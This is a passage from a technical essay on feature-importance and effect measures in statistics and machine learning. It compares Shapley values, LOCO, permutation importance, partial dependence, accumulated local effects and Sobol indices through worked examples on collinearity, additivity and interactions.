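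Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether the scores should be true to the model or true to the data. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) makes a similar distinction, with marginal sampling for explaining a model and conditional sampling for explaining the system it describes. This helps in choosing between two kinds of Shapley value, but it does not settle whether proxies deserve credit. LOCO on the population regression and the minimal axiom both concern only the data, yet both give a proxy no credit because it adds nothing once the other predictors are known. The two sides disagree about whether importance means information that only this predictor has or any information it has. The first meaning suits a doctor deciding whether to order one more test, while the second suits a doctor who can order only one, for whom a good proxy is worth nearly as much as the original.

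*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes splitting each Shapley value into a part that comes from the model and a part that comes from dependence between features, so that an analyst can report the two separately. In the proxy example, the marginal value of $X_2$ is zero and its conditional value is $\rho x_2/2$, so all of the conditional value comes from dependence.

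### When two predictors are exactly equal

If $X_1 = X_2$ in every case, it is no longer clear whether a predictor is absent. The functions $x_1$, $x_2$, $\tfrac12(x_1 + x_2)$ and $3x_1 - 2x_2$ differ only where $x_1 \neq x_2$, so they make identical predictions on all possible data. Yet $X_2$ is absent from the first, $X_1$ is absent from the second, and the other two use both.

Permutation importance follows whichever formula the analyst happens to have. If the predictors have variance 1 and $Y$ is $X_1$ plus independent noise, the score of each predictor under squared error is twice its squared coefficient:

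| Fitted function | Score of $X_1$ | Score of $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 2 |
| $\tfrac12(x_1 + x_2)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $3x_1 - 2x_2$ | 18 | 8 |

Each row correctly describes the formula, but none can be a fact about the population, because the population is the same in all four. Cho and Joseph describe this as an identifiability problem, because under perfect collinearity the joint distribution of the data does not determine which coefficients are nonzero. The functional dependence axiom then has no definite meaning, since there is no fact about which predictors $\mu$ is a function of. Reyero Lobo and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring that no predictor be an exact function of the others, and they recommend removing duplicates or keeping one predictor from each group beforehand.

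Verdinelli and Wasserman use perfectly dependent predictors to criticize both LOCO and Shapley values. They consider $Y = \beta X_1 + \gamma X_2 + \dots + \gamma X_d + \varepsilon$, where all $d$ predictors are equal and have variance 1. If $\gamma = 0$, only $X_1$ appears in the formula, but its LOCO score is zero and its Shapley value is $\beta^2/d$, which is tiny when $d$ is large. If $\beta = 0$, $X_1$ does not appear, but its Shapley value can be large, because it gets an equal share, $\gamma^2(d-1)^2/d$, of the total $\gamma^2(d-1)^2$. (The paper prints the total as $\gamma^2d^2$.) Verdinelli and Wasserman call these scores misleading. But the two cases differ only in scale, since in both $Y$ is a multiple of the same variable plus noise. No measure based on the distribution of the data could give $X_1$ a high score in one case and zero in the other.

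When two predictors are exact copies, giving them equal scores seems more reasonable than giving zero to the one the formula omits. Janssen and colleagues make equal scores for copies an axiom, and Pries and colleagues likewise argue that two predictors with the same information should score the same. This rule contradicts the zero property for a given $f$. If $f(x) = x_1$ and $X_2$ is a copy of $X_1$, equal scores mean either giving a nonzero score to $X_2$, which $f$ does not use, or giving zero to $X_1$, the only predictor it uses.

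If the correlation is 0.999 instead of 1, normal data cover the whole plane, so absence is well defined again. But the difference $X_1 - X_2$ has a standard deviation of only 0.045, so a sample of ordinary size still contains little evidence about which of the two predictors the outcome depends on.

### Zero scores for predictors that the function does use

The two-way form also requires that any predictor with a score of zero be absent from $f$, which most measures do not guarantee. LOCO gives two identical predictors scores of zero, even if $f$ depends strongly on one of them. A main-effect score can be zero for a predictor that acts only through interactions.

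Scores based on prediction error can also be zero for a predictor the function does use. Let $f(x) = x_1$, and let $Y$ be independent of $X_1$. The model depends entirely on $X_1$, but shuffling $X_1$ does not change the average error because the predictions were already no better than random, so the permutation score is zero. This is the right answer for a measure of predictive usefulness, but it would mislead someone trying to find out which predictors the model uses.

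Marginal Shapley values do not depend on prediction error and are always zero for absent predictors, but they can also be zero for predictors the function uses. Scientists often average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over the data and discard the features with low averages. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that this is unsafe, even when the average is exactly zero. Using a linear program, they constructed a function on data that lie on a ring, such that the marginal Shapley value of the first feature is zero at every data point although the function clearly varies with it.

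A smaller example works the same way and needs no computer. Let the data consist of four equally likely points, $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and let

$$f(x) = x_1(1 - 4x_2^2).$$

At every data point $f(x) = x_1$, since $x_1$ is zero whenever $x_2$ is not. Yet the marginal Shapley value of $X_1$ is zero at every data point. Consider $(1, 0)$, where the average prediction of zero is the starting point. If $X_1$ enters first, $X_2$ is drawn from its marginal distribution, so it is 0 half of the time and $\pm 1$ otherwise. The expected output is then $\tfrac12(1) + \tfrac12(-3) = -1$, and $X_1$ contributes $-1$. If $X_1$ enters second, the expected output goes from 0 to 1, and $X_1$ contributes $+1$. These two contributions average to zero. The same happens with signs reversed at $(-1, 0)$, and at the other two points every contribution of $X_1$ is zero.

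So $X_1$ has a marginal Shapley value of zero on all of the data, while $X_2$ gets full credit for an output that always equals $x_1$. This happens because $f$ takes the value $-3$, but only at combinations such as $(1, 1)$ that are not in the data. Marginal sampling evaluates $f$ at those points, and the behavior of $f$ there cancels its behavior at the observed points.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds if the analyst checks the extended support, which contains all combinations of values that could occur if the predictors were independent. The marginal Shapley value of $X_j$ is zero at every point of the extended support if and only if $f$ does not depend on $x_j$ there. They also prove an approximate version: if a predictor's average importance over the extended distribution is small, removing it changes the predictions only a little. They extend this result to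 KernelSHAP, the most popular algorithm for approximating these values.

The fix is to shuffle every column of the data independently before computing and averaging the absolute SHAP values. In the four-point example, the shuffled data include $(1,1)$, where the SHAP value of $X_1$ is $\tfrac12(-1) + \tfrac12(-3) = -2$. The four corner points make up a quarter of the shuffled data and each has an absolute SHAP value of 2, so the average for $X_1$ rises from 0 to 0.5.

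The guarantee helps analysts discard features safely, but it can lead them to keep features they could drop. On the same four points, the function $x_2 + x_1x_2^2$ always equals $x_2$, so an analyst could drop $X_1$ without changing any real prediction. Marginal Shapley values still give $X_1$ a positive average, with or without shuffling, because $f$ depends on $X_1$ at combinations of values that never occur.

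## Additive recovery

After absent predictors, the next simplest case is a predictor that enters $f$ only through a term of its own. If

$$f(x) = f_j(x_j) + f_{-j}(x_{-j}),$$

then moving $x_j$ from one value to another changes the prediction by the same amount in every case, whatever values the other predictors have. The function $f_j$ is then a complete description of what $X_j$ does. Additive recovery means getting that description back, either as a curve or as a number that summarizes the curve.

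### Three effect curves

An effect curve plots a typical prediction against $x_j$, averaged in some way over the other predictors. It has additive recovery if it equals $f_j$ plus a constant whenever $f$ is additive in $X_j$, meaning $f(x) = f_j(x_j) + f_{-j}(x_{-j})$. The constant doesn't matter, because moving a constant from $f_j$ to $f_{-j}$ leaves $f$ unchanged.

The most popular of the three curves is partial dependence, which Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, introduced along with gradient boosting, a method that builds a model out of many small regression trees. It is the average prediction when $X_j$ has the value $x_j$ and the other predictors keep their usual joint distribution:

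$$\text{PD}_j(x_j) = E\big[f(x_j, X_{-j})\big].$$

One estimates the partial dependence function at a value $x_j$ by setting the predictor to that value in every row of the data and averaging the predictions, then repeats this for a grid of values. This is marginal sampling, so the model has to extrapolate when the predictors are correlated.

The conditional-mean curve avoids extrapolation by averaging only over cases that really have the value $x_j$, or a value close to it:

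$$M_j(x_j) = E\big[f(X) \mid X_j = x_j\big].$$

When $X_j$ is the only known predictor, the earlier Shapley value function $v^{\text{marg}}$ is the partial dependence curve, and $v^{\text{cond}}$ is the conditional-mean curve.

Accumulated local effects (ALE) are the work of Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, which appeared in a journal in 2020. The same two researchers later drew up the list of seven properties. They wanted a curve that uses only realistic combinations of predictors, as the conditional-mean curve does, but without mixing in the effects of other predictors. Their solution was to average the changes in $f$ instead of its values. For a differentiable $f$,

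$$\text{ALE}_j(x_j) = \int_{x_{\min,j}}^{x_j} E\left[\frac{\partial f(X)}{\partial x_j} \,\Big|\, X_j = z\right] dz - c,$$

where $x_{\min,j}$ is near the smallest observed value and $c$ makes the curve average zero over the data.

The general definition uses finite differences because a tree's prediction is a step function, which makes its derivative useless here. The analyst divides the range of $X_j$ into $K$ intervals. For each row in an interval, they evaluate $f$ with $x_j$ set to the right end and to the left end, keeping the row's other values fixed, and subtract the left result from the right. Averaging these differences within each interval and taking a running sum of the averages from left to right gives the curve. This takes two evaluations of $f$ per row, compared with $K$ per row for partial dependence.

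For example, suppose $f_j(x_j) = x_j^2$ on the range from 0 to 1, divided into ten equal intervals. The average changes in the intervals are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.19. The running totals are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and so on up to 1, which are the squares of the right endpoints.

### Two proofs and a failure

For partial dependence, substitute the additive form into the definition:

$$\text{PD}_j(x_j) = E\big[f_j(x_j) + f_{-j}(X_{-j})\big] = f_j(x_j) + E\big[f_{-j}(X_{-j})\big].$$

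The last expectation is a single number that does not depend on $x_j$, so the curve is $f_j$ plus a constant.

For accumulated local effects, the derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_j$ is $f_j'(x_j)$ in every row, so its conditional average at $z$ is $f_j'(z)$. Integrating gives

$$\int_{x_{\min,j}}^{x_j} f_j'(z)\,dz = f_j(x_j) - f_j(x_{\min,j}),$$

which is again $f_j$ plus a constant. With finite differences, $f_{-j}$ has the same value at both ends of the interval and cancels. Apley and Zhu compare this to paired differences in experiments, where measuring the same subject under two treatments removes whatever is peculiar to the subject.

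The same substitution shows why the conditional-mean curve fails:

$$M_j(x_j) = f_j(x_j) + E\big[f_{-j}(X_{-j}) \mid X_j = x_j\big].$$

If the predictors are dependent, the second term generally varies with $x_j$. This is omitted variable bias, as when an analyst regresses the output on $X_1$ alone and attributes to $X_1$ the effects of other predictors correlated with it.

Take the two standard normal predictors with correlation 0.9 and let $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$. The partial dependence curve for $X_1$ is $x_1 + E[X_2] = x_1$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 1 everywhere, so the ALE curve is also $x_1$. The conditional-mean curve is $x_1 + E[X_2 \mid X_1 = x_1] = x_1 + 0.9x_1 = 1.9x_1$. Changing the second term changes the slope of the conditional-mean curve for $X_1$, and leaves the other two curves correct:

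| Function | Slope in $x_1$ | Partial dependence | ALE | Conditional mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| $x_1 - x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

In the second row, the conditional-mean curve shows almost no effect for a predictor that $f$ uses, and in the third it shows a strong effect for a predictor that $f$ ignores. Grömping (2020) writes in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models* that Friedman criticized this curve in 2001 and that she knows of no scientific recommendation for it.

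The two successful proofs require $f$ to be additive over different regions. Partial dependence evaluates $f$ at every combination that marginal sampling can produce, so $f$ must be additive at all of them. The proof for the ALE curve requires additivity only near the data. Suppose the data lie in a narrow band around the line $x_2 = x_1$, and $f$ equals $x_1 + x_2$ inside the band but is quite different outside it. The ALE curve still recovers $x_1$ if the intervals are narrow, but the partial dependence curve also depends on the values of $f$ outside the band. A flexible model trained on data from an additive process can easily be additive near the data but not elsewhere.

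Apley and Zhu warn against concluding from a recovered curve for $X_2$ that the outcome would follow it if $x_2$ moved across its whole range while $x_1$ stayed fixed. When the predictors are highly correlated, most of that path lies outside the data, where the outcome's behavior is unknown even if $f$ is exactly additive. They prefer to interpret the curve as local effects, each valid near real cases, joined end to end to show the overall shape.

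Additive recovery also conflicts with the requirement, which many statisticians like, that the components of a decomposition be uncorrelated. When $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ and the predictors are correlated, the correct terms $x_1$ and $x_2$ are correlated too, so a method that returns uncorrelated main effects cannot recover them.

### From curves to scores

The natural way to turn a curve into a score is to take its variance over the data. A flat curve has variance zero, and a curve that moves the prediction a lot over the range where most cases lie has a large variance. The unknown constant drops out. If the curve has additive recovery, then whenever $f$ is additive in $X_j$ the score is

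$$\text{Var}\big[f_j(X_j)\big].$$

For $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ with a correlation of 0.9 between the predictors, partial dependence and ALE both give each predictor a score of 1. The conditional-mean curve gives each predictor a score of $1.9^2 = 3.61$, which is 95% of the output's total variance of 3.8.

Scores that do not come from curves can also have this property. Suppose $Y = f(X) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is independent noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. After the analyst shuffles $X_j$, the prediction error becomes $\varepsilon + f_j(X_j) - f_j(\tilde X_j)$, because the other terms cancel. Its mean square is $\sigma^2 + 2\,\text{Var}[f_j(X_j)]$, so the permutation importance is twice the variance form. This relies on $f$ being the true regression. Otherwise, the model's errors may be correlated with $f_j(X_j)$, in which case the score also depends on them.

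Marginal Shapley values satisfy the property without any assumption about $Y$. When $X_j$ is added to a set of known predictors, the expected output changes by $f_j(x_j) - E[f_j(X_j)]$, regardless of which predictors are already in the set. This change is therefore the Shapley value of $X_j$, and its mean square over the data is $\text{Var}[f_j(X_j)]$.

LOCO is a borderline case because, for the population regression, it equals $E\big[\text{Var}[f_j(X_j) \mid X_{-j}]\big]$, which depends on the correlation between the predictors but not on the other terms of $f$. In the example it is 0.19 instead of 1. Zhu and Apley want the score to depend only on the random variable $f_j(X_j)$, which rules out LOCO, though people disagree about whether a score should ignore correlation.

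Their main argument for the property comes from linear regression. If $f(x) = \beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2$, raising $x_1$ by one unit changes the output by $\beta_1$, regardless of $\beta_2$ and the correlation between the inputs. A score that depends only on $X_1$'s own term will match this. This matters most to someone who may later control $X_1$ separately, such as an engineer who can set one of two process temperatures that used to rise and fall together.

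### The link to zero scores and to linear agreement

The variance form implies a zero score for absent predictors. If $X_j$ is absent from $f$, then $f$ is additive in $X_j$ with $f_j = 0$, which has zero variance. As a partial converse, if $f$ is additive in $X_j$ and the score is zero, then $f_j(X_j)$ is constant over the data, so $X_j$ makes no difference to the prediction in any case that occurs.

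The looser wording, that the score should depend only on $f_j(X_j)$, doesn't guarantee that absent predictors score zero. For example, a measure that gives every predictor a score of 5 satisfies it. The looser wording guarantees only that absent predictors share the same score, since they all have the same constant term. In practice, every serious candidate for the score (the variance, the standard deviation, the range of the curve) is zero for a constant, so the difference between the two wordings rarely matters.

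Verdinelli and Wasserman's linear agreement axiom is closely related. It requires that if the population regression is linear, $\mu(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1x_1 + \dots + \beta_dx_d$, the score of $X_j$ should be $\beta_j^2$. Under the variance form, the same regression gives

$$\text{Var}[\beta_jX_j] = \beta_j^2\,\text{Var}(X_j),$$

which equals $\beta_j^2$ when $X_j$ has variance 1. Linear agreement is therefore the linear case of additive recovery, up to the scale of $X_j$.

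The scale of the predictors matters if they have units. Suppose a prediction rises by 2 for each meter of height, and heights have a standard deviation of 0.1 meters. Then $\beta^2 = 4$ and the variance form gives $4 \times 0.01 = 0.04$. If height is measured in centimeters instead, the coefficient is 0.02, so $\beta^2$ falls to 0.0004, but the variance form still gives 0.04. Anyone who uses the axiom literally should standardize the predictors first.

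Both versions also need the term itself to be well defined, which it is not when two predictors are exact copies of each other.

### Finite steps, interactions and products

A forward marginal effect is the change in one case's prediction when $x_j$ rises by a chosen step $h$:

$$f(x_j + h, x_{-j}) - f(x_j, x_{-j}).$$

If $f$ is additive in $X_j$, this effect equals $f_j(x_j + h) - f_j(x_j)$, because the other terms cancel as they do in the ALE curve. With $f(x) = x_1^2 + x_2$ and a step of 1, every case with $x_1 = 2$ has an effect of $9 - 4 = 5$, whatever $x_2$ is. Recovery holds in each case separately because the effect is not an average. If cases with the same $x_1$ have different effects, $f$ is not additive in $X_1$.

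Apley and Zhu extend the property to interactions. They define ALE effects for pairs and larger groups of predictors, and prove that if $f$ contains interactions of at most $k$ predictors, the ALE effect for each group of $k$ recovers the correct interaction, up to functions of fewer predictors. For example, if $f(x) = x_1x_2$ and the two predictors are standard normal with correlation $\rho$, the ALE effect for the pair is $x_1x_2 - \tfrac12\rho(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$. The product is unchanged, and each extra term involves only one predictor.

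Products are harder. Suppose that $f(x) = f_j(x_j)\,f_{-j}(x_{-j})$. The partial dependence curve is

$$\text{PD}_j(x_j) = f_j(x_j)\,E\big[f_{-j}(X_{-j})\big],$$

which has the shape of $f_j$ up to a multiplicative constant, however the predictors are correlated. For the ALE curve, the average derivative at $z$ is $f_j'(z)\,E[f_{-j}(X_{-j}) \mid X_j = z]$. If $X_j$ is independent of the other predictors, the expectation is a constant and the curve again has the shape of $f_j$. Without independence, the expectation can change with $z$ and distort the shape. So Apley and Zhu prove multiplicative recovery for ALE only under independence, and acknowledge that partial dependence does not need that condition.

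The multiplicative constant can be zero, and then there is little left to recover. For $f(x) = x_1x_2$ with standard normal predictors, the partial dependence curve for $X_1$ is $x_1E[X_2] = 0$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which averages $\rho z$ among cases with $X_1 = z$, so the ALE curve is

$$\text{ALE}_1(x_1) = \tfrac12\rho(x_1^2 - 1).$$

Apley and Zhu doubt that multiplicative recovery is desirable when the predictors are dependent. If $\rho$ is large and positive, raising $x_1$ among real cases tends to raise the output when $x_1$ is positive and lower it when $x_1$ is negative, as in a quadratic. One could therefore argue that the ALE curve is more informative than the flat line. But they consider the debate "largely academic", since nobody should interpret main effects on their own when there is a strong interaction.

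### Grömping's case for partial dependence

Grömping rejects this defense. Her test case is a regression with an interaction,

$$f(x) = 200 + x_1 - 0.5x_2 + 0.1x_1x_2,$$

where the predictors are jointly normal, $X_1$ has mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and $X_2$ has mean 50 and standard deviation 5. The partial dependence curve for $X_2$ is $210 + 0.5x_2$ at any correlation. The ALE curve is the same straight line (up to a constant) when the predictors are independent, but it bends when they are correlated. Its slope is $-1.3 + 0.036x_2$ at correlation 0.9 and $2.3 - 0.036x_2$ at correlation $-0.9$.

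| Correlation | Slope of partial dependence | ALE slope at $x_2 = 40$ | ALE slope at $x_2 = 50$ | ALE slope at $x_2 = 60$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-0.9$ | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.86 |

The bend comes from the interaction, which makes the slope of $f$ in $x_2$ equal to $-0.5 + 0.1x_1$. At correlation 0.9, cases with $x_2 = 40$ have an average $x_1$ of 6.4, so their average slope is 0.14.

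Grömping objects that ALE attributes part of an interaction to a main effect merely because the predictors are correlated. In her view, ALE has the same flaw in estimating slopes that the conditional-mean curve has in estimating $f$ itself. If Apley and Zhu can excuse this because main effects are hard to interpret when there are interactions, the same reason would excuse the conditional-mean curve. She also shows that a linear regression fitted without the interaction would give $X_2$ a slope of 0.5 at all three correlations, as partial dependence does.

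The parallel with the conditional-mean curve seems overstated. That curve is wrong for $x_1 + x_2$, where there is no interaction and the right answer is undisputed, while the ALE curve is correct. Grömping has shown that the two curves measure different things once there is an interaction. At $x_2 = 40$, partial dependence averages the slope over every case's value of $x_1$, including values that rarely occur with $x_2 = 40$, whereas ALE averages it only over the cases that have $x_2 = 40$. Someone who plans to change $x_2$ slightly for those cases would want the ALE slope.

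Grömping concedes that partial dependence has a severe extrapolation problem when a flexible model is fitted to correlated predictors. She proposes drawing separate partial dependence curves for groups of cases with similar values of the correlated predictor, each over only the range of $x_2$ found in that group. She also points out that an analyst can approximate a partial dependence curve with little computation by shuffling the column for $X_j$ and then computing the ALE curve. This works because shuffling makes $X_j$ independent of the other predictors, and under independence the two curves differ only by a constant for any $f$.

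### The best additive summary

Even when $f$ is not additive, one can ask how much of it a set of one-predictor curves can convey. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, prove that if the predictors are mutually independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive summary of $f$. Let $c_j(x_j) = \text{PD}_j(x_j) - E[f(X)]$ be the centered curve. Then among all sums of one-predictor functions,

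$$g(x) = E[f(X)] + \sum_{j=1}^d c_j(x_j)$$

has the smallest mean squared difference from $f$.

The proof is short. Let $r = f(X) - g(X)$ be what the summary misses. Under independence, partial dependence equals the conditional mean, so $E[f(X) \mid X_j] = E[f(X)] + c_j(X_j)$. The other curves average zero given $X_j$, and hence $E[r \mid X_j] = 0$ for every $j$. This makes $r$ uncorrelated with every function of a single predictor, and so with every additive function. For any additive function $a$, it follows that

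$$E\big[(f - a)^2\big] = E\big[r^2\big] + E\big[(g - a)^2\big],$$

which is smallest when $a = g$.

The share of variance left out, $E[r^2]/\text{Var}[f(X)]$, comes entirely from interactions. For $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ with independent standard normal predictors, the three terms are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so the curves leave out one third of the variance. As Selbæk and Hammer note, explaining a model through one curve per predictor loses the same information as replacing the model with its best additive approximation.

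Independence is essential here, although additive recovery itself does not need it. At correlation 0.9, the partial dependence curves for $x_1x_2$ are still flat, so their sum captures none of the variance. But an additive function can do far better, because

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac12(x_1^2 + x_2^2) - \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2)^2,$$

and the last term is nearly constant when the predictors stay close together. The best additive function captures 98.9% of the variance, and the sum of the two ALE curves captures 98.0%. This weakens Grömping's objection somewhat. The part of the interaction that the ALE curves pick up is, among real cases, almost indistinguishable from a pair of main effects.

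Selbæk and Hammer also tried this on 13 real data sets with four kinds of model, measuring how well the sum of the curves reproduced the model's predictions on held-out cases. The average $R^2$ was 0.702 for partial dependence and 0.713 for ALE, a difference too small to favor either method. The missing 30% can't all be attributed to interactions, because multiplying each partial dependence curve by a fitted coefficient raised the partial dependence average to 0.805. If the predictors were independent, such rescaling could not help, apart from sampling error.

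Their simulations suggest that dependence among the predictors is the main reason. When the predictors were independent, rescaling the partial dependence curves changed $R^2$ by at most 0.4% for three of the four kinds of model, and slightly lowered it for random forests. When the correlation was 0.85, rescaling improved $R^2$ by 3.9% to 59%, depending on the model.

### Functions that are not additive in the predictor

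Additive recovery does not constrain the score of $X_j$ when $f$ is not additive in $X_j$. For $f(x) = x_1x_2$ with a correlation of 0.9 between the two predictors, the variance of the partial dependence curve is 0 and the variance of the ALE curve is 0.405. Both measures have the property, so it gives no reason to prefer either score.

Additive recovery does not require similar functions to have similar scores. It fixes the score of $X_1$ in $x_1 + x_2$, but not in $x_1 + x_2 + 0.001x_1x_2$, which makes almost the same predictions. A measure could give $X_1$ a score of 1 for the first function and 50 for the second and still satisfy the property. Trained forests and neural networks are almost never exactly additive in any predictor, so for most models people want to explain, additive recovery constrains the score only if the measure also varies smoothly with $f$.

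## Main effects and total effects

A predictor that interacts with others has no single term for a score to recover. If $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, raising $x_1$ by one unit changes the prediction by $1 + x_2$, which is 2 when $x_2 = 1$ and 0 when $x_2 = -1$. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example, plotting how predicted bike rentals change with the hour of the day. The curve differs in shape between working days and days off, which the average curve hides.

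A predictor's main effect score measures its average effect, while its total effect score also includes its interactions with other predictors. Zhu and Apley want both scores on the same scale, so that the difference between them shows how much the predictor works through interactions. They therefore require the total effect to be at least as large as the main effect, with equality exactly when $f$ is additive in the predictor. A pair of scores from the 1990s meets this requirement when the predictors are independent, but the total can be smaller than the main effect when they are correlated.

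### The functional ANOVA decomposition

If the predictors are independent, any $f$ with finite variance splits into a constant, a function of each predictor, a function of each pair, and so on:

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k) + \dots + f_{1\dots d}(x).$$

This is the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition. Wassily Hoeffding introduced it in 1948, and Ilya Sobol' later built on it to study how a computer simulation's output depends on its inputs, so it is also named after them.

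One builds the pieces from the bottom up. The constant $f_0$ is the average prediction. The main effect is $f_j(x_j) = E[f(X) \mid X_j = x_j] - f_0$. The piece for a pair is whatever the pair explains beyond that:

$$f_{jk}(x_j, x_k) = E[f(X) \mid X_j = x_j, X_k = x_k] - f_j(x_j) - f_k(x_k) - f_0.$$

Each piece averages to zero over any one of its predictors while the others stay fixed. Any two pieces are therefore uncorrelated, because at least one of them contains a predictor that the other lacks, and their product averages to zero over that predictor. So $\text{Var}[f(X)]$ is the sum of all the $V_A$, where $V_A$ is the variance of the piece for the set of predictors $A$.

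With 12 predictors there are 4,095 pieces besides the constant, too many to report. Two indices summarize the ones that matter for $X_j$:

$$M_j = \text{Var}\big[E[f(X) \mid X_j]\big], \qquad T_j = E\big[\text{Var}[f(X) \mid X_{-j}]\big].$$

The main index $M_j$ is the average drop in output variance from learning $X_j$. The total index $T_j$, which Homma and Saltelli introduced in 1996, is the average output variance that remains after learning every predictor except $X_j$ (*A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, 2025). Software usually divides both by $\text{Var}[f(X)]$.

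The main index is simply $V_j$. For the total index, the law of total variance gives

$$T_j = \text{Var}[f(X)] - \text{Var}\big[E[f(X) \mid X_{-j}]\big].$$

Averaging $f$ over $X_j$ removes every piece that contains $x_j$ and leaves the others alone, so the subtracted term is the variance of the pieces without $x_j$. What remains is

$$T_j = \sum_{A \ni j} V_A = V_j + \text{the variance of every interaction that involves } X_j.$$

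Since variances can't be negative, $T_j \ge M_j$. The two are equal only if every interaction involving $X_j$ has zero variance. In that case $f$ is additive in $X_j$, meaning that it is the sum of $f_j(x_j)$ and terms that don't depend on $x_j$.

Someone who can choose the inputs can estimate both indices from nearly the same runs of the model. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) describes the usual design. It starts with two independent tables of inputs, $A$ and $B$, with $N$ rows each. Each predictor $x_j$ then gets its own copy of $A$, in which the $x_j$ column comes from $B$. A row of $A$ and the matching row of the copy differ only in $x_j$, so half the mean squared difference between their outputs estimates $T_j$. A row of $B$ and the matching row of the copy share only $x_j$, so the covariance of their outputs estimates $M_j$. This takes $N(d+2)$ evaluations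 for all $d$ predictors. With 12 predictors and $N = 1{,}000$, that is 14,000 evaluations, compared with 13,000 for the total indices alone.

### Two examples with independent predictors

Zhu and Apley use the function

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + 2(x_1 - 0.5)(x_2 - 0.5),$$

with both predictors uniform between 0 and 1. The constant is 1, the main effects are $x_1 - 0.5$ and $x_2 - 0.5$, and the interaction is the last term. A uniform variable on this range has variance $1/12$, so

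$$M_1 = \frac{1}{12}, \qquad V_{12} = 4 \cdot \frac{1}{12} \cdot \frac{1}{12} = \frac{1}{36}, \qquad T_1 = \frac{1}{12} + \frac{1}{36} = \frac{1}{9}.$$

The definition of the total index gives the same answer. With $x_2$ fixed, $f$ is a straight line in $x_1$ with slope $2x_2$, so the variance of $f$ is $4x_2^2/12 = x_2^2/3$. The average of $x_2^2$ is $1/3$, so $T_1 = 1/9$. The slope ranges from 0 to 2, but the main effect depends only on its average, 1.

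The gap between the indices is closely related to Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic, a measure of interaction. The H-statistic is the share of the output's variance that remains after subtracting the partial dependence curve of $X_j$ and the joint partial dependence of all the other predictors. With independent predictors, this equals $(T_j - M_j)/\text{Var}[f(X)]$, which here is $\frac{1}{36} \div \frac{7}{36} = \frac17$. Herbinger and colleagues point out that nobody has established what value of the H-statistic counts as high.

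The second example is a pure product, $f(x) = x_1x_2$, with independent standard normal predictors. Since $E[x_1X_2] = 0$ for every $x_1$, and likewise for $x_2$, both main indices are zero. The interaction accounts for all of the variance, which is 1, so both total indices are 1. An analyst who dropped predictors with no main effect would drop both and could fit only a constant.

Now suppose that $X_2$ has mean 10 instead of 0, and still has variance 1. We can write $x_1x_2 = 10x_1 + x_1(x_2 - 10)$, so $M_1 = 100$ and $T_1 = 101$, while $X_2$ still has a main index of 0 and a total index of 1. The product is now almost entirely a main effect of $X_1$. The share of the variance due to interaction therefore depends on the distribution of the predictors as well as on the formula.

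### How much of an interaction each score counts

The common importance measures differ in how they account for interactions, even when the predictors are independent. Suppose two predictors have main effects with variances $V_1$ and $V_2$ and an interaction with variance $V_{12}$.

- **Shapley share of the variance.** If $X_1$ enters first, it adds $V_1$ to the explained variance. If it enters second, it adds $V_1 + V_{12}$. The average is $V_1 + V_{12}/2$.
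- **Mean squared local Shapley value.** For a single case, the Shapley value divides each piece of the decomposition equally among its predictors, as Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, explain. So $X_1$ gets $f_1(x_1) + \tfrac12f_{12}(x_1, x_2)$. The mean square of this is $V_1 + V_{12}/4$, because squaring turns the half into a quarter.
- **Permutation importance under squared error.** If $Y$ is $f(X)$ plus independent noise, the score is the mean squared difference between two predictions that differ only in $x_1$. That is twice the total index, or $2(V_1 + V_{12})$.

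The same reasoning applies to interactions of any size. The table gives the weight of an interaction of $k$ predictors in each score, and the scores for the uniform example and for the function $x_1x_2 + 0.6x_3$ with independent standard normal predictors.

| Score | Two predictors | Weight on a $k$-way interaction | $X_1$ in the uniform example | $X_1$ in $x_1x_2 + 0.6x_3$ | $X_3$ in $x_1x_2 + 0.6x_3$ |
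|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main index | $V_1$ | $0$ | 0.083 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Mean squared local Shapley value | $V_1 + V_{12}/4$ | $1/k^2$ | 0.090 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Shapley share | $V_1 + V_{12}/2$ | $1/k$ | 0.097 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Total index | $V_1 + V_{12}$ | $1$ | 0.111 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Permutation importance | $2(V_1 + V_{12})$ | $2$ | 0.222 | 2 | 0.72 |

The last two columns show that these differences can change a ranking. $X_3$ is the most important predictor according to the main index and the mean squared local Shapley value, but the least important according to the other three scores. The scores disagree only because they credit each predictor in an interaction with a different share of its variance. Extrapolation and correlation can't explain the disagreement, because the model is the same and the predictors are independent. The mean squared local Shapley value gives much less weight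 to interactions among many predictors. In a five-way interaction, it gives each predictor 1/25 of the variance, so the five together get only a fifth.

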